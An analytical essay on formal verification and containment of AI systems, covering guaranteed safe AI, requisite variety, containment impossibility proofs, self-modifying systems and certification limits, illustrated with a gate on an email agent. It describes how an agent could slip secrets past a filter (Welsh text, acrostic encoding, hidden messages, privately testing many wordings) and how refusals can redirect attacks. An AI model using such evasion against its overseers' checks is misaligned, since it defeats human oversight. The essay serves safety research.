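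Ray then repeated the other 389 tasks and compared the outcomes task by task. With the 3-billion judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a refusal can steer the agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the 22 cases may be ordinary variation between runs, since the number of successful attacks on these tasks without the gate also varied, from 45 the first time to 38 the second.

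### Can anyone specify harm?

If people could define harm formally, a checker wouldn't need a fallible judge. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set provable limits on what an AI system may do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general design. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes its three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's output, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the output against both.

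One property discussed was that an AI must refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. In the comments on *Provably safe AI*, a review of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, one reader objected that nobody knows how to define "virus" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs, let alone "terrorist" or "help". Even "dog" is too hard to define this way, because a formal definition would have to turn the roughly 3 million numbers in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour picture into the probability that the picture shows a dog. The best function anyone has for this is a trained neural network, so proving that an AI meets the definition would show only that it agrees with another network.

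Other critics doubt the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers could guarantee that the software had no internal bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal of this kind for DNA would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

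Supporters reply that a world model can be vague as long as it errs on the safe side. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a checker could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole human body. The checker could compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This rule would also reject some useful gene therapies. It shows that a formal rule about viruses is conceivable, though it would require reliable predictions about a huge number of protein pairs. It also tests for entry into human cells rather than for harm, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass.

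In the discussion of *Provably safe AI*, Omohundro argues that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Examples include rules against programs reading outside their memory, robots crashing into things, and programs exposing private information. If "private" refers to files that someone has labelled, a program can track the labels, as FORGE does, and a proof can cover the rule. But if it means anything a reader could learn about a person from the text, the rule again needs a judge. *A list of core AI safety problems* also proposes a narrower goal, which is to specify the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, without specifying human values as a whole.

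AI systems could help write the specifications, but another reader of *Provably safe AI* pointed out that someone then has to check that pages of mathematics mean "no one can fly this plane into a building". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI tools suggest definitions and search for surprising consequences, while people review the result.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formally specifying a safe chatbot seems intractable because language is too open-ended, and recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Its goals also include containing AI systems that can exploit human psychology. A commenter on the paper asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation.

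Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but definitions of harm have not advanced nearly as much. The British research agency ARIA funds a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas. ARIA (2025) explains that the people running it dropped a planned machine-learning team because they expected many of the necessary AI abilities to arrive soon anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that work had gone to tools for modelling and proof. The people running the programme had also become less hopeful that countries would soon agree to put such checkers around powerful AI.

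Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the rules mostly concern software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, funded with £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

World models are also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that programs can formally analyse, and cites early work that measures how far such models deviate from the real system. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, since errors in memory, planning or execution can still lead to harmful decisions.

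### Simpler rules as substitutes

Designers often replace a rule about meaning with one that a simple checker can enforce. For the assistant, the substitutes include:

| Substitute rule | What it lets through | What it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Email only people on the approved list | Personal data sent to an approved account that a thief controls | Directions to the office for a new client |
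| Send at most 200 characters to anyone else | A passport number | A long public report |
| Send nothing that a file labelled "personal" may have influenced | A diagnosis in a file nobody labelled | A harmless reply written after the assistant read such a file |
| Send only what a person has approved | A violation the person overlooks | An urgent harmless email when nobody is available |

A size limit can prevent bulk theft, though it can't protect a single short secret. If the assistant may send strangers at most 10 kilobytes a day, leaking a 1-gigabyte customer database would take about 270 years. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a much stricter limit, meant to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers. The AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This works for some mathematical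 problems but not for emails, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

A gate can check a human signature exactly, but the signature shows only that someone approved the text. That person is then the judge and has their own miss rate and false-block rate. Ray's results cover human review only if the reviewer never approves a violation. Reviewers may also have too much to read. If the gate with the 3-billion judge had sent its doubtful calls to a person, they would have had to review 78% of everything the agent tried to do.

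The approved list is the only substitute in the table that fully enforces the rule about personal data as written, because it blocks every email to an unapproved recipient. Suppose 10% of the assistant's harmless emails go to people who aren't on the list. The list alone blocks that 10%. If the judge from the four-score example checks emails to unapproved recipients instead, its false-block rate of 25% means that the gate blocks only 2.5% of harmless emails. But one in ten attempts to send personal data to an unapproved recipient then succeeds.

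## Does a general system need an equally general overseer?

A simple program can enforce a daily cap or an approved list even when the agent it restricts can write any text and run any program. Several researchers argue that such a program can't be enough, because an overseer has to be roughly as general as the system it oversees.

The oldest version of this argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The disturbance sets the row of the table below. The regulator then selects a column based on that row to try to produce outcome *a*.

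| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it would have no answer to 3. In general, suppose a table has r rows and c columns, and no column contains the same outcome twice. Then at most c rows can share an outcome, so the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the outcomes, disturbances and regulator's moves satisfy

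$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{regulator}}$$

A gate can only allow or refuse what an agent proposes. If the agent can propose 1,000 different emails, the law of requisite variety seems to imply that the gate must accept at least 500 different outcomes, some of which may be harmful.

But the law doesn't apply to such a gate, because refusing an email always has the same outcome, that nothing is sent. Ashby excluded tables with repeated outcomes in a column because they can make the regulator's game too easy. The gate is more like a tortoise's shell, which Ashby contrasts with a fencer who has to parry each attack differently. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts another term for this kind of passive protection, so the regulator needs less variety.

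The law is more relevant when refusal is not enough. A safety filter that has to steer an aircraft out of many kinds of dive needs a suitable range of manoeuvres. The law also concerns only the moves available to the regulator, not the difficulty of choosing between them, so even a gate with two moves may face a very hard decision.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program can always decide correctly whether to stop a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person. By their definition, people can contain such a system if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act.

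Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T and then harms people. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T halts, so a perfect predictor of harm would solve the halting problem. The script that emails a passport number after another program finishes works the same way.

A gate can nevertheless contain HaltHarm. If T never halts, nothing happens. If T does halt, HaltHarm attempts the harmful operation and the gate blocks it. This is easy because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harming people is an explicit operation in the system's language, which a designer could forbid. In reality, harm has no single command, so the gate's main problem is recognising harmful actions, which the proof about HaltHarm doesn't address.

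The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless. A designer who accepts some unnecessary refusals doesn't need to meet that requirement. In a 2016 preprint with the same title, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they limited this claim to "total containment" and allowed that approximate methods might at best achieve an arbitrarily small error rate.

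*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that people need to predict particular programs, not every program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of states before halting. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed, but couldn't prove, would never halt. In 2024, an online collaboration settled these cases and proved that the five-state record of 4,098 symbols is the maximum. The proof assistant Coq checked the proof, which it could not have found on its own.

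The example also shows a limit. Alfonseca and colleagues note that any method for deciding these cases has to become more complex, without bound, as the number of states grows. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. If a proof checker uses consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements about safety will have no proof, so the checker will have to refuse a safe system. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also use Gödel's theorem, along with the halting problem, to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable.

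CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions because they think a system needs full generality to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require arbitrary programs. But many current agents can run any script they write, and they would be much less useful without that ability.

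### When a system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that change their own programs. Such a system might be safe today and install an unsafe successor tomorrow. Let φₓ be the function that program x computes, P the set of safe functions, and Φ(x) the successor of x. The programs whose status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after the change form the set

$$\{\,x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\,\}$$

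Gumbau Mezquita assumes that if two programs compute the same function, their successors do too. Whether a program keeps its status then depends only on what it computes. If some programs keep their status and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its status.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether the successor will be safe, even when the current system is known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict the result. The only question that no algorithm can decide in general is whether the current program is safe.

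The conclusion still holds, as a different example shows. Suppose a program's answer to input 0 is the text of another program, which becomes its successor. Even if the current program answers every input, its successor could be any program, so no algorithm can always tell whether the successor will also answer every input.

Nobody can predict in every case how a system will behave if it may install any program it writes. But a gate that enforces a daily cap on transfers doesn't have to. It adds up the transfers of any successor the system installs, just as it added up the original system's. This works only if the system can't rewrite the gate or send money by another route, both of which Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor rule out.

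### A checker with a blind spot

Gumbau Mezquita next argues that a simple checker will approve some unsafe successor. The proof concerns a checker whose verdict depends only on how a system responds to a fixed set of test inputs. In the proof, the successor responds exactly like the current system except on one input w outside this set, where it breaks the rule. Both systems give the same answers in the test, so a checker that approved the current system also approves the successor.

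Changing the tests each time doesn't guarantee that a checker will catch systems that break the rule. Gumbau Mezquita shows that if a checker follows a predetermined schedule of finite tests and never rejects a system that passes them all, some sequence of successors will pass every test while breaking the rule at every stage. The construction relies on knowing the schedule, so it doesn't work against secret random tests, but those would still usually miss a single bad input among billions.

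No algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs one by one, which is a good argument against certifying a system by testing alone. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument too broadly, to every checker that finishes, even though a checker may also read the program or a proof about it. For example, a short proof can show that a program that doubles whole numbers always returns an even number, without running the program on any input. If the program were changed to return 7 for one input, the proof would no longer be valid.

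A gate avoids the problem in another way, because it doesn't require anyone to guess w in advance. If the successor receives w and attempts a transfer above the cap, the gate checks that transfer like any other. The gate can't catch actions that bypass it or harms that its rule doesn't cover.

### Overseers for the overseers

Gumbau Mezquita argues that, because of the blind spot, an adequate overseer must be able to represent everything the system might do. It must therefore be Turing-complete, which makes its own behaviour as hard to certify as the system's. Adding more overseers doesn't solve the problem, because a finite tower of them always has an uncertified one at the top and an infinite tower never reaches a certified one.

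Gumbau Mezquita applies this to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI models can supervise more capable ones. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. On this view, any judge simple enough to certify will miss some violations.

The theorem about towers relies on the extra assumption that every overseer also rewrites itself without effective limits. A Turing-complete overseer can instead be a fixed program that people have proved correct, such as Keel, the proof checker for Linux. A tower can end with a checker like this.

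The system under examination can also help a weak judge check its work. For example, Lean's kernel can check a proof that it could never have found. Debate tries to give the judge similar help on questions without formal proofs, but a persuasive false argument may mislead the judge.

A more general overseer would not solve the original problem either. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, simple or general, so if the task is to predict all behaviour of arbitrary programs, even an overseer far more capable than the system would get some programs wrong.

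### Restricting the changes

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the main theorem need not apply if a system may choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. The price is that the system loses some of its ability to improve itself. It is enough that every permitted change preserves the rule:

$$\varphi_x \in P \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P$$

If the original system obeys the rule, its successor does too, and so does every later one.

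How much designers must restrict changes to the agent depends on the rule. To preserve the daily cap, they only have to stop the agent from changing the gate, its records and its control over payments. The agent could rewrite all its other code every day, in ways that nobody can predict, and the cap would still hold. A rule such as "every medical answer is correct" would require much tighter restrictions, because almost any change to the agent could affect whether its answers are correct. The daily cap also shows that Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

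Designers could instead allow any change that comes with a valid proof. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system would then have to give up safe changes whose proofs are too long. It would also have to wait for each check, because a successor that started work before its check finished would be acting without a certificate. Linux already accepts both drawbacks for eBPF programs.

### Building from parts that halt

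Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid arbitrary programs from the start in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Designers would begin with components they have proved to have a desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. A few components can produce infinitely many systems, all with the same guarantee.

Halting is one such property. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. An agent that runs a language model in a loop might never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps. A "judge" program can then check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default.

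Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true if input length is limited, because a program can then try every input. Without a limit, some properties stay undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether some input makes it return 7. Even with a limit, there may be too many inputs to check. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable bound, but a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 years to check that many.

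Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system can be infeasible, and that a self-modifying system might take on any finite configuration. A guarantee would therefore have to cover all of them. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. His proof turns any Turing machine into a formula that describes the machine's run from its first step until it halts. Some finite structure satisfies this formula exactly if the machine halts. A program that could decide whether the formula's negation holds in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

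This rules out a general method for checking every rule across all finite configurations, but not the main proposal of Melo and colleagues, because it would only require designers to have proofs about the components and the permitted ways of combining them. A self-modifying system could follow the same restrictions.

A more serious difficulty is that few useful properties are as easy to preserve as halting. If two components halt, running one after the other also halts. Secrecy is harder to preserve, because one component may read a secret and another may send it out, even if each is harmless alone. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still not do what people want, and say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

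### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying that AI systems meet a rule can be sound, complete and fast, though it can have any two of these qualities. A sound procedure approves only systems that meet the rule, a complete one approves every system that does, and a fast one runs in polynomial time. Exact neural network verifiers are sound and complete but can be very slow. Methods that only track ranges of values are sound and fast but fail to certify some safe networks. Scoring systems on a set of tests is fast and can be complete, but it isn't sound.

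Agarwal's argument is partly computational. Verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete, so a sound and complete method can't be fast in every case unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete method altogether. Agarwal notes that a deployed language model with a fixed maximum input length and limited precision isn't strictly Turing-complete, so only the result about speed applies to it.

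The other part is about evidence. A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them although only one is safe. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish them. A sound procedure that used only these tests would have to reject both. With n tests and the least favourable limit on θ, it would wrongly reject a range of aligned classifiers at least this wide:

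$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

But θ is the classifier's only parameter. A checker that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, and that check is sound, complete and fast. Like Gumbau Mezquita's blind-spot proof, Agarwal's theorem about evidence therefore covers only checkers that sample a system's behaviour.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network's output had to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. A method that tracks ranges certified a smaller square with 49% of the area, but could not certify the next one, with 64%, or the whole square. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the limit on evidence, but the method failed because its ranges are too loose, and it doesn't sample inputs at all. An exact verifier could easily check the whole square, because the 32 neurons divide it into at most 529 regions in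 which the network is linear.

Agarwal advises anyone who claims a system is safe to say which of the three qualities they gave up, which rule and inputs the guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem about evidence.

### When the checker has to understand the content

A checker's lack of generality matters most when a rule depends on meaning. To enforce the rule about personal data by reading emails, a gate has to recognise a secret however the agent expresses it. The agent might write in Welsh, hint at a diagnosis, or encode a passport number in the first letters of ten sentences. A gate that can't process Welsh can't determine whether the Welsh email reveals a secret, even though it only has to choose between "allow" and "refuse". Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can produce some harmful content that much weaker filters cannot recognise.

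A capable system may also be able to run a simple checker itself. To sketch why no perfect verifier exists, Melo and colleagues imagine a model that contains the verifier's code, works out the verifier's verdict on it, and then does the opposite. Knowing the checker's code doesn't help an agent break the daily cap, because the code allows only transfers within the cap. The same knowledge helps much more with a classifier, because the agent could privately try thousands of wordings and send only one that the classifier will accept. A stronger classifier may make this search harder, but it is also more difficult to analyse.
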